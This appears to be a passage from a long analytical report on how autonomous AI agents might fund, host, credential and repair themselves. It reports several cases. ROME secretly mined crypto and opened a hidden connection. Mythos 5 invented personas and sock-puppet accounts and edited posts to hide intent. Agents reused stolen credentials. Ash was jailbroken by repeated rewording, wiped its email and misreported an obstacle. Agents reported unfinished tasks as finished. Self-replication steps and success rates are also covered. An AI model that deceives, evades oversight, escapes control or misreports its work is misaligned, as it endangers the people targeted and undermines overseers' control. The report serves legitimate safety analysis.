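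Newer models have probably improved on these rates. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 long professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% and several other models pass more than 40%. Unlike many freelance commissions, these tasks have verifiable outcomes, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

#### Longer jobs and the cost of retries

Bigger jobs pay more, but they may also fail more often. *Agent economics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a two-hour task, and the risk of failure is the same every hour, it has a 25% chance of finishing a four-hour task and about a 3% chance of finishing a ten-hour one. On average, it needs two attempts to finish the two-hour task and 32 to finish the ten-hour one. Each ten-hour attempt also costs five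 times as much, so finishing the ten-hour task costs 80 times as much on average. A follow-up, *On economics of A(S)I agents*, assumes that success rates fall more slowly but still concludes that costs eventually become unaffordable.

The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer, which does not fit the exponential argument. Agents finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail at some tasks a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. The argument may still hold within one kind of work, such as coding, but an agent that can choose its jobs can avoid the kinds at which it usually fails.

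#### The price of freelance work

The freelance market that agents would enter is also changing. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Profiles, education, job history and ratings together became 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. This favours cheap newcomers with no history, such as most agents, but it also lowers what they can charge.

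Demand has fallen especially for small jobs, the natural starting point for an unknown agent. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) that Upwork's management saw AI reducing contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Clients who once paid for a translation or a poster now make it themselves with a chatbot, so an agent that offers the same service competes with a subscription its customer already has.

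The market for AI-related work looks stronger, though the evidence here is also mixed. Huxiu reports that Upwork's generative AI and creative contracts grew by 90% in a year, but that pay per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, finds larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. Both findings can be true if AI projects pay more than other projects but less than they did a year earlier.

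### When income comes close to cost

Each extra dollar of daily income extends an agent's runway by more than the one before. With $600 in reserve and costs of $15 a day, an agent with no income lasts 40 days. If it earns $5 a day it lasts 60 days, at $10 it lasts 120, and at $14 it lasts 600. At $15, its income covers its costs and the money never runs out.

Backing an agent gets cheaper as the agent earns more. If an agent costs $15 a day to run, a $30 gift lasts two days when it earns nothing and thirty days when it earns $14 a day. A hobbyist who couldn't afford to keep Sami running could support an agent that was only a dollar a day short.

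An agent can also get closer to break-even by spending less. *Self-Sovereign Agent* makes a similar point in reply to the objection that self-sufficiency is too difficult, arguing that an agent only needs to be profitable in some narrow field or for some periods. Between jobs it could wake rarely and cost almost nothing. At three cents per idle wake-up, the 61 cents a day from Sami's book would pay for twenty wake-ups, but not for any writing or the server.

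An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money, because jobs arrive irregularly. For example, an agent might cost $15 a day to run and get a $450 job at random times, once every thirty days on average, so its expected income equals its costs. If it starts with $150, it can wait ten days for its first job, and the chance that none comes in that time is about 72%. With $600 it can wait forty days, and the chance of running out first falls to about 26%. A backer who lends it money between jobs could therefore keep it running, and might get the loan back.

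A rogue agent that leaves its developer's machines has the hardest start because it has no funds unless it has already earned or taken some. A backed agent with the same skills starts with whatever its backer gives it. With $600, it would have forty days to look for its first customer.

Competition could also make it harder for agents to break even. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that agents able to copy themselves cheaply will drive down pay for standard digital tasks. Backed agents would push pay down further, since a backer can let an agent work at a loss while it builds a reputation. An agent without a backer would have to cover its full costs at those lower rates or leave the market.

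### Crime as a source of income

An agent that can't earn enough legally might turn to crime. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent built to maximise revenue may discover that illicit work pays much better than legal work, even if nobody intended this. People already use language models for spam, phishing and other fraud. According to the paper, good alignment training should make agents less likely to turn to illicit work but won't rule it out.

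If a backer covers an agent's shortfall, the agent doesn't need criminal income to survive, but a backer who wants a share of the profits may push it towards crime. A rogue agent without a backer is under neither influence, but it urgently needs money and may already have lost the restraints its training was supposed to provide.

Criminal income also brings risks that the break-even condition leaves out. Victims complain, payment companies freeze funds, and investigators have a reason to look for the agent. The agent might take in enough money to run for months and still lose its server the same week.

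There is little direct evidence on how often a shortage of money would lead an agent to crime. Masumori and colleagues saw none of their agents pursue harmful escalation, seize resources or try to escape containment, even as the agents' balances ran down. But people were watching the agents and could stop them at any time, and the researchers say the result does not guarantee safety. The agents also received an allowance before a shortage of money could become long-term.

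## Compute: where the agent and its model run

Most of an agent's money goes on compute, so a backer can also help by providing it directly. The backer can rent a small server and pay a provider for access to a model, rent graphics processors and run an open-weight model on them, or run both the agent and its model on a computer they own.

### A rented server and a hosted model

Most of the agents described so far run on a rented server and call a hosted model, which costs far more than the server. Dedalus Labs, which rents out small cloud machines, charges about $33 a month for an always-on virtual processor and about $11 for each gigabyte of memory, so a machine with one of each costs about $44 a month. La Nación's *Por qué los agentes de IA son la nueva obsesión* describes SAIRI, an OpenClaw agent that the Argentine programmer Santiago Siri set up on a cloud server. SAIRI used $500 of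 Claude calls in one month, about eleven times the price of the small server. That is about $17 a day, close to Sami's allowance.

For that money the agent can use the most capable models on sale, but the backer can delete the server, the host can close the account, and the model provider can refuse the agent's requests. The host may itself depend on another host. In *Trial time consumed during Platform Outage*, taulespueyo, a customer of the hosting company Railway, says the whole platform went down on 19 and 20 May 2026 because Google Cloud had suspended Railway's account. An agent on Railway would have stopped even if its backer had paid every bill.

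A lost server is fairly easy to replace because the agent's identity files are small. A backer who has a copy of them can start the agent again on another machine. If the model provider refuses service, the agent has to run from the same files on another company's model, and it may work less well or behave differently.

### Rented graphics processors

The company that made an open-weight model can't stop an agent that runs on it, because the company can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. The backer and the host of the graphics processors are the main parties who can still stop the agent.

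The price depends mostly on how much memory the model needs. All its weights must fit in the graphics processors' memory, with room left for the text the model is working on. Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model in use by October 2026, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the hourly rent in May at $1 to $2 for an A100 and $5 to $8 for a pair of H100s, which are faster and also have 80 gigabytes each. The table applies those prices to models of three sizes and to the $600 each OpenLife agent started with.

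| Model size | Memory for the weights | Processors | Rent per day | How long $600 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters (Qwen3.8 27B) | 54 GB | One A100 | $24 to $48 | 12 to 25 days |
| 122 billion (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | 119 GB | Two H100s | $120 to $192 | 3 to 5 days |
| 500 billion, at two bytes each | 1,000 GB | Thirteen H100s | $780 to $1,248 | Less than a day |

The middle model takes up only about one byte per parameter because Air and colleagues used a compressed copy. Compressing the largest model the same way would roughly halve its rent.

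Even the smallest of these costs more per day than Sami's $15 allowance. Hosted-model providers charge for the tokens an agent uses, while the rent on a graphics processor runs all day. If an agent wakes 48 times a day for a minute each time, its processor is idle for more than 23 hours. Renting a processor makes more sense for someone who runs several agents. Ten agents taking turns on one A100 would each cost $2.40 to $4.80 a day, plus the cost of their small servers.

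The backer also gives up some capability. The best open models trail the best hosted ones by a few months, according to an essay by the programmer Sigil Wen quoted in *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency* (Cookie, 2026). But the best open models are large, so a backer who can afford only one A100 has to accept a bigger gap.

### A machine the backer owns

If an agent runs on a computer that its backer owns, no hosting company can close the account. Krebs on Security reports that Summer Yue ran to a Mac mini when an agent began deleting email, and anyone who can unplug such a machine can stop the agent. The model provider can also cut the agent off if it calls a hosted model. If it runs an open-weight model on the backer's computer instead, hardly anyone can stop it except the owner or someone who gets into the machine or the building.

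A backer can also buy a computer instead of renting one, and then pay only for electricity. Suppose a computer that can run a 27-billion-parameter model costs $3,000 and draws 500 watts around the clock. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $1.80 a day. Compared with renting an A100 at $24 a day, the computer pays for itself after 135 days. After that, the backer pays only the $1.80 a day, which even a backer who has lost interest might keep paying.

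Local hardware limits the size of the model an agent can run. Infobae's *Un joven programador lanzó un asistente de IA* (2026) describes Underdog, an assistant that runs on the user's own Mac or Windows PC with an adapted version of Qwen3.8 27B. Wen, whose company makes it, says it compares well with Claude Opus 4.6 on some tests. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and was one of the two models behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. If Wen is right, a home computer in October could run an agent of roughly that standard, but this is a founder's description of a new product, which may do worse on many other tests.

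### Automaton and Conway Cloud

Eight months before Underdog, Wen released a very different product called Automaton, a free program meant to let an agent pay for its own compute. The project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, defines an automaton as a self-improving, self-replicating agent with "No human operator required."

A person downloads the program and starts it. On the first run, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet, uses the wallet to get an access key, and asks the person for a name, a first set of instructions and the creator's wallet address. After that, the agent works in a loop without waiting for approval. It buys what it needs from Conway Cloud, the same company's service, which sells servers, domain names and access to models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5. The agent pays in stablecoins such as USDC, and no human has to open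 an account.

The credit balance determines how the agent runs. With plenty of credit, it uses a leading model and wakes often. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops tasks that can wait. At the critical level, it makes as few model calls as possible while it looks for income, and at zero it stops. The documentation also lists three laws for every automaton. The first forbids harming people and takes priority over survival.

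The creator can still read the agent's status and logs, has full rights to audit any change it makes to its own code, and can add money with a single command (the documentation's example adds $5). An automaton that never earns anything can therefore keep running as long as its creator keeps adding money, as the OpenLife agents did on their daily allowance.

An automaton that pays all its bills still depends on one company, Conway Cloud, for both its server and its model. "No human operator required" is true in the narrow sense that nobody has to approve each purchase after the first run. If Conway Cloud closed, every agent that relied on it would lose both services at once. An agent could in principle buy them elsewhere, but most other hosts and model providers expect a human customer, and Conway Cloud was built to get around that requirement. Anthropic or OpenAI could also affect thousands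 of agents at once by cutting off Conway Cloud's access to their models.

The service also relied on human operators. In the documentation, Wen reports buying more servers to make room for new automatons. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview from 19 February, Wen was loading server credit $1,000 at a time, the agents were using it up within minutes, and Wen had maxed out several personal credit cards. If Conway Cloud was selling compute for less than it cost, Wen was a backer of every agent on it, but if the agents were paying in full, the cards only covered the gap until their payments arrived. It is unclear from the summary which was the case, but either way the service depended on a human operator's personal credit.

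#### Buterin's criticism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, objected in a post on the day of that interview. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes the post, which begins "Bro, this is wrong." Buterin argued that it is bad to lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, meaning how far an AI can go before a person reacts to what it has done. In his view, this leads current systems to produce large amounts of worthless content, and he expects it to raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity as systems become more powerful.

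Buterin also disputed that the agents were sovereign, because the models they run on belong to large, centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*.

These objections support different conclusions. If two companies can cut off most automatons, the agents are easier to stop than Wen's advertising implies, and so less dangerous. The danger would grow if later agents ran capable open-weight models on machines that no single company controls.

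Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* reports the software executive Nader Dabit's reply that crypto has always advanced through strange experiments released before anyone understood their value. In the TBPN interview, Wen argued that it is safer to build such agents in public, where others can watch them develop, than in private. These are reasons to allow the experiment, but the agents still depend just as much on Conway Cloud and its suppliers.

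### What became of the automatons

In the interview that TBPN Digest summarises, Wen said thousands of agents regularly checked for new versions of the software. That suggests they were running, but the figure is Wen's own, and Wen has the most to gain from a high number.

In *Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis), an automaton called Fortune Cat reports that it has run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, or nine and a half days, and has $7.61 of credit left. That would last twelve hours at Sami's rate of spending, but Fortune Cat used a cheaper model. It lists several ways for an agent to earn money but doesn't say how much it has earned, and it asks readers for tips. It had also started 371 child agents, all of which had stopped. Most were probably meant to be short-lived, since Fortune Cat advises giving child agents tasks of four hours at most, but it also blames the stoppages on network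 faults, timeouts and too little money.

In late May, SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* dated the project's last code change to about a month earlier and rated the maintainers as inactive. The company had begun by selling servers to agents with no owner. In October, it announced $13.5 million of funding and launched Underdog, an assistant that has an owner and needs no server. 智东西's *华人00后做“本地Muse”，被硅谷AI圈疯抢，a16z和Anthropic都投了* (2026) adds that Underdog works without an internet connection.

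Nobody seems to have published a later count of automatons still running, so their survival rate is unknown. A smaller service with the same pay-or-stop rule, build or die, gives some idea. On its Product Hunt page, *build or die*, the builder reported that 13 of the first 23 agents had stopped. One of them had spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week, so its budget was under $77. By May 2026, the service's page *The Graveyard* listed 66 stopped agents. Most had used up their deposits, but users had ended some early, including one after seven wake-ups. The people who launched these agents could have topped up the deposits, but most evidently chose not to.

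### Compute without a backer

A rogue agent that leaves its developer's machines has to find others. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, says the agent could either pay for outside compute itself or run on hardware whose owners are paying without knowing it is there.

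An agent that starts with no money will struggle to pay for compute. A single A100 costs at least $24 a day, while Sami's book sales brought in 61 cents. If the agent can't pay, it has to run on other people's machines.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that an agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency on the hardware used to train it. A research team affiliated with Alibaba was training ROME when its activity set off security alarms. The agent had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The researchers found no instruction to do either in the prompts. They tightened the restrictions and changed the training to stop it from happening again.

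ROME is evidence that an agent can start to divert compute for a purpose nobody gave it, but much weaker evidence that an agent could keep itself running that way. ROME was already running on powerful hardware that other people had paid for, so it didn't have to find a machine, rent one or break into one. Mining would have given it only money, which it would still have had to use to get a place to run. The people who saw the alarms also controlled both the machines and the model.

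#### The self-replication study

Air and colleagues tested the harder step of moving to a new machine. They told models to break into another computer on a test network, copy a model's weights and software there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 attempts (19%) and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48 (33%). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 6% for Opus 4, which was released nine months earlier.

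The copies could then copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. In the main experiments, where each round had a different target, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate fell from 19% in the first round to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Multiplying these rates gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through all three rounds without a retry. An agent outside the laboratory could retry, but each failure might alert somebody.

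The tests were easier than reality in several ways, most of which the researchers list. Each target had one simple weakness, none of the usual defences, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. The agent received the target's address, and the target always had enough memory and disk space for the model. On the open internet, an agent would have to search for such machines. The researchers think this is probably the main obstacle, since few servers reachable from the internet have suitable graphics processors. The study also told the models to copy themselves, so it did not test whether they would try on their own. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

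Opus 4.6 achieved its 81% by copying Qwen's weights, because it had no access to its own. An agent that copied another model's weights would leave behind any unwanted goals that arose in its own training. To keep those goals, it would have to get its own weights out of its developer's data centre and then find hardware large enough to run them.

Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubt that an agent could copy its model to another machine unnoticed, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Both may be right, since the transfer would be harder to notice at an AI company than at a business that doesn't work with models. The AI company would also have the graphics processors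 needed to run the model.

Later work has removed some of these obstacles in the laboratory. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype that ran its model on machines it had taken over. In October, Anthropic reported that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the tasks self-replication requires but struggled to complete the whole process reliably, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic thought such models could do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the paper interesting but exaggerated. Outside the laboratory, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical that month, although agents had already broken out of test environments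 and into other companies' systems.

An agent that got onto somebody else's machine would not keep it for long. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, and 30 to 60 minutes for an agent to copy itself. The ten-day figure comes from ordinary break-ins, and a company may notice a model sooner if it occupies an expensive processor that the company wants to use. The agent would need a new machine every week or so, while a backer with a $3,000 computer could run it on the same machine for years.

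## Credentials: accounts, identity checks and borrowed names

An agent that rents a machine needs an account with the company that owns it, and opening the account often requires a name and a bank card. The term "credentials" covers three different things, and an agent can have one without the others.

A *secret key*, such as a password or the key to a crypto wallet, is a string of characters that gives access to whoever has it. An *account* is an arrangement with a company, which can close it even if the agent still has the keys. Only a person or a registered company has a *legal identity*, which lets them sign a contract and be held to it in court. Most keys come with an account, and an account at a bank or a large cloud host usually depends on somebody's legal identity. A crypto wallet requires neither an account nor a legal identity, which is why so many of these agents use cryptocurrency.

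A backer can supply an access key, an account and a legal identity in minutes. Suppose a man has had an account with a hosting company for years, under his own name and card. He logs in, creates an access key and pastes it into his agent's settings. The agent can now use his account and, as far as the host can tell, has his legal identity. This is quick because he already has a passport and a bank account, which take longer to get.

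### Why a legal identity is the hardest to get

An agent can make some keys for itself. *Automaton* creates its own wallet on its first run. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that each agent generate a permanent identifier when it starts, backed by cryptographic keys, and build up a reputation under it. Other parties could then check that they were dealing with the same agent as before. The cryptography proves only that the agent holds a certain key, so a bank would still have nobody to sue over an unpaid debt, although the paper describes the proposal as making the agent a legal entity as well as a digital one.

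Banks look for a person even when the customer is a company. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, when a limited liability company asks an American bank for credit, the bank looks the company up in the state registry, finds out who manages it, and contacts those people to confirm that they approve. US rules require banks to have procedures that give them a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity.

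The paper argues that this procedure cannot carry over directly to AI agents. It proposes that agents do business through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", and prove their authority with a digital signature, which a bank could check in 100 to 300 milliseconds. For now, an agent can open a bank account only if a human vouches for it.

### How models did on RepliBench

RepliBench is the UK AI Security Institute's set of replication tests. According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the tasks include passing the "know your customer" identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. Others test whether a model can obtain weights, copy itself onto new compute and stay there.

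The Institute tracked 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining compute and money, but less well at copying themselves onto the compute and keeping access to it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) seem less impressed in the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026. They wrote that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing an identity check to get cloud computing. The accompanying test results came from the Institute and covered two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both scored highly on obtaining compute and less evenly on other tasks.

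A model can score well on obtaining compute and still fail identity checks, because an average can hide failure at an essential step. If a model passed 19 of the 20 evaluations and failed only the identity check, it would score 95% but still be unable to open a bank account. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones. AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try.

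It is hard to tell whether the February finding still holds, because nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with current models. As of 26 October 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer RepliBench results. In China, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assessed the risks of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added a new self-replication scenario. But it defines self-replication as deploying a working copy on other machines without human supervision, which doesn't specify how the model would get an account on those machines.

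Models have improved a lot since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current ones would probably do better at the parts of an identity check that depend on skill, such as filling in forms and answering follow-up questions. Skill helps less when the check requires something the agent doesn't have, such as a passport that matches a living person's face. The finding is probably out of date for light checks, but no published result overturns it for strict ones.

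### The false identities of July 2026

Many services ask for no documents, and in the summer of 2026 AISI found out by accident what an agent can do on them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a routine test in which seven models made 122 attempts to solve a cybersecurity puzzle. In ten of those attempts, an agent went beyond the puzzle and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5, a model to which Anthropic restricts access, and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

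In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who refused the code. According to the Institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the agent opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then opened a second account to pose as another human user and endorse the first one's work. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered coming back under a new name.

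iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also opened accounts, registering with six internet service providers of various kinds and getting past four CAPTCHAs. In another run, Mythos 5 deliberately left its GitHub login where other agents working on the same test could find it. Later agents did use accounts left behind in this way, so an account can outlast the agent that opened it.

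For the test, the Institute had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the puzzle look impossible to solve within the rules. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents set up like this attacked real targets. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly says that an AI system asked to hack will hack. She sees more immediate danger in people who deliberately equip capable agents to do harm.

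It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 believed that the people it deceived were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. In September, AISI reported that the newer GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

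These doubts matter a great deal for judging the model's intentions, but much less for judging whether it can open an account. GitHub's sign-up process was real, and the agent completed it regardless of what it believed, which is good evidence that an agent can get an account under a false name. But the agents wanted the accounts only to solve a puzzle, and the whole incident took place within four days, so it provides no evidence that an agent could keep an account for months.

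### What a false name gets an agent

An agent can use a false name to sign up for services that don't check identity documents. It can post, send messages and store files within minutes, and if the company closes the account, it can invent another person and start again. But the new person has no history, and an agent needs one to sell its work or persuade a stranger. Mythos 5 tried to get around this by having one invented person vouch for another, but this failed because people read the code and didn't trust it. The Institute concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

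Having a backer doesn't guarantee that an account stays open either, as Sami's bans showed.

An invented person is of little use where a service checks documents, because no passport or company record matches the name. Some checks also require a live face. Help Net Security's *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity* (2026) describes a product that detects automated activity and, when the risk looks high, requires proof that a real person is present and has authorised it. This check can take place when a customer opens an account, changes who controls it or makes a large withdrawal. The description comes from Sumsub, which sells the product, and doesn't show how often an agent gets through.

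An agent might avoid an identity check by using an account whose owner has already passed it. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials. In a separate test, an OpenAI model found the login details for a real website and used them to operate it. No human backer was involved in either case, so an agent can obtain credentials and use other people's accounts without one.

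Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who’s behind AI agents* (2026) reports that large US banks are finding AI agents inside customers' accounts. Most log in with the customer's permission and password, so to the bank they look exactly like the customer and, at first, much like someone using a stolen password. One bank executive said the industry struggles to tell one agent from another, let alone an authorised agent from a rogue one.

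An account borrowed from a human backer can keep an agent going for years, while a stolen one might last only days or weeks. If the owner of a stolen account reads their statement once a month, they will notice a strange payment after about two weeks on average. They are likely to complain, and the bank will then lock the agent out. A backer who sees the same payment does nothing, because they approved it. If the bank asks for a fresh photograph or a phone call, the backer can provide it.

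Banks are also making borrowed accounts less useful. Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, according to Biometric Update, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them. Most institutions are moving towards letting agents read an account but not make payments from it. A backer who has handed over a password would then also have to approve each payment themselves. This fits how payment systems generally work. Herve Tourpe and Sonja Davidovic of the International Monetary Fund point out, in a paper summarised in Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*, that the usual identity checks are based on the assumption that a human explicitly approves each transaction.

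### What lending a name costs the backer

Every account a backer opens for an agent leaves a record of who opened it. Someone who pays for a server, a model provider, a mailbox and a web address has given their name to four companies. If hosts keep closing the agent's account and the backer opens a new one each month, that adds twelve more records in a year. A host that has closed one account may also refuse the same customer a second time. A backer using their real name can't switch to another, as an agent using false names can. A bank that objects to the agent will also close the backer's own account.

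So far, these records mostly show who opened an account, not whether that person or an agent took a particular action. Financial companies want to address this with "know your agent" checks. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists what a company would need to find out, including who operates the agent, which person or company is legally behind it, which accounts and wallets it can use, how much it may spend and how to withdraw its authority.

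The checks are at an early stage. In September, Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies, a Chinese financial technology company, called them the industry's next compliance challenge (Gordon, 2026, *'Know your agent'*). Two months later, Visa, J.P. Morgan's payments unit Kinexys and others were still running pilots (Daly, 2026, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*). Socure, an identity company, plans to release a credential in the second quarter of 2027 that shows whom an agent represents.

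*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal from November, goes further. Every agent would be registered to a responsible person or company, and organisations could turn unregistered agents away. The customer would get a verifiable record of what the agent did in their name, which the proposal presents as protection in a dispute with the organisation. But if the agent had sent fraudulent invoices, the same record would tie the backer to each of them.

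It is less clear what the backer would be liable for. *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found that no country had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the European Union's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside the authority it was given. Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, told Scientific American that people have to take responsibility for what agents do because humans create them and give them their tasks.

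A trail of records poses almost no risk to a researcher or artist who is open about running an agent, but it may be the riskiest thing a backer can provide if they expect the agent to break the law, since investigators can follow it. A backer who wants to stay anonymous can still send cryptocurrency to the agent's wallet, or run the agent on a home computer with an open-weight model, although the home internet connection will also be in somebody's name.

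## Code updates: who repairs the agent when something breaks

An agent can stop working because of a software fault even if it has money in its wallet, a running server and accounts in good standing. A backer can log in and fix the fault, but the agent can fix it only if enough of its own software still works.

### Why a long-running agent breaks

An agent's code can break even if nobody edits it, because the services it uses keep changing. A website redesigns its login page, a mail service drops an old way of connecting, or a model provider changes its request format. Providers also retire old models, and an agent whose settings name a retired model gets an error on every call until somebody enters a new name. The new model may then follow the same instructions differently. No provider can retire an open-weight model that runs on a backer's own computer, but the websites the agent visits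 will still change.

The software that runs the agent also has faults. In January 2026 the developers of ElizaOS, an open-source program for running agents, fixed a plugin that had caused bots to malfunction on the chat service Discord. A permission problem and errors related to conversation length were to blame, according to the community update from ElizaOS (2026). An agent on the older version would have needed somebody to install the fix.

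Agents also change their own files. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), an online dashboard for the Northeastern University experiment, counts 707 edits to text files by three agents in 22 days, or about 32 a day. Any of those edits can introduce a mistake that the agent will read as fact the next morning. The files can also grow without limit. When one researcher asked two agents to remember every conversation, each created a file that got longer with every exchange. The researcher then sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. Shapira and colleagues note that the agents never told their owner about the growing storage use.

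Other people can also work out how to get past an agent's defences. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to follow a shared "constitution" that the researcher could edit, then added harmful instructions to it. Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the instruction, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Unless somebody improves the agent's defences, a patient attacker can keep trying until something works.

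### Repair from outside and self-repair

A person can repair an agent from outside by logging in to its server, changing a file or installing an update, and restarting the program. This works even if the agent has stopped completely.

An agent that repairs itself must use the same loop it uses for everything else. The timer fires, the Gateway assembles a prompt, the model replies with a request, and the Gateway carries it out. If a tool fails at the last step, the model receives the error message and can try something else. If the timer, the Gateway or the connection to the model fails, the model receives no information about the problem.

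This is why an agent that damages its own code may be unable to fix it. Suppose an agent edits the Gateway's settings to save money and leaves out a comma. The Gateway restarts, cannot read the file and exits. The model would notice the missing comma at once if it could read the file, but it needs the Gateway to do that. A backer could put the comma back in a minute.

If somebody had installed a separate program to restore the previous settings after a failed start, it could undo the agent's own mistake. It would not help if a provider had changed its interface, because the old settings would no longer work either.

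Damage to an agent's memory can be harder to notice, since the agent keeps running. Around 10 February, a researcher opened a new private channel with Ash under the display name of Ash's owner. Ash accepted the false identity. At the researcher's request, it wiped the files that held its memory and character, and it took the name Amber. Ten minutes after the first rewritten memory file, Ash saved another that still called it Amber. Agents of Chaos reports that Ash got its old name back only in a separate recovery session. An agent that learns who it is from its files has nothing else to check them against, but its owner remembers the agent and may have a backup.

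### What agents repaired in 2026

Ash also broke its own email. A researcher had asked it to delete a message, but it had no tool for that. It proposed resetting the whole mail setup on its machine, asked for confirmation, and went ahead. Ash lost access to email, but the message remained on the provider's server. "You broke my toy," its owner wrote, and reinstalled the software by hand. Ash was still running and could use a command line, but it had needed a lot of human help to set up email the first time.

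Ash could have fixed another problem sooner than it did. Its automatic mail checker had not run for about ten hours when a researcher complained that Ash kept telling them their emails had arrived empty. Ash blamed a failed connection to the mail service, said it could not fix this itself, and suggested waiting for its owner. About half an hour later, the researcher asked what was stopping it. Within three minutes, Ash had found a second mail tool on its own machine, read the messages and replied. The connection it had blamed was working. Ash had the skill and access it needed, but it hadn't noticed the fault, misdiagnosed it at first, and looked for another tool only under pressure. It also worked around the mail checker without repairing it.

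Shapira and colleagues saw the same passivity in their agents, which rarely scheduled work for themselves and usually asked a human for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. The agents also reported unfinished tasks as finished. A false report of a repair is worse than no report, because the owner stops looking for the fault.

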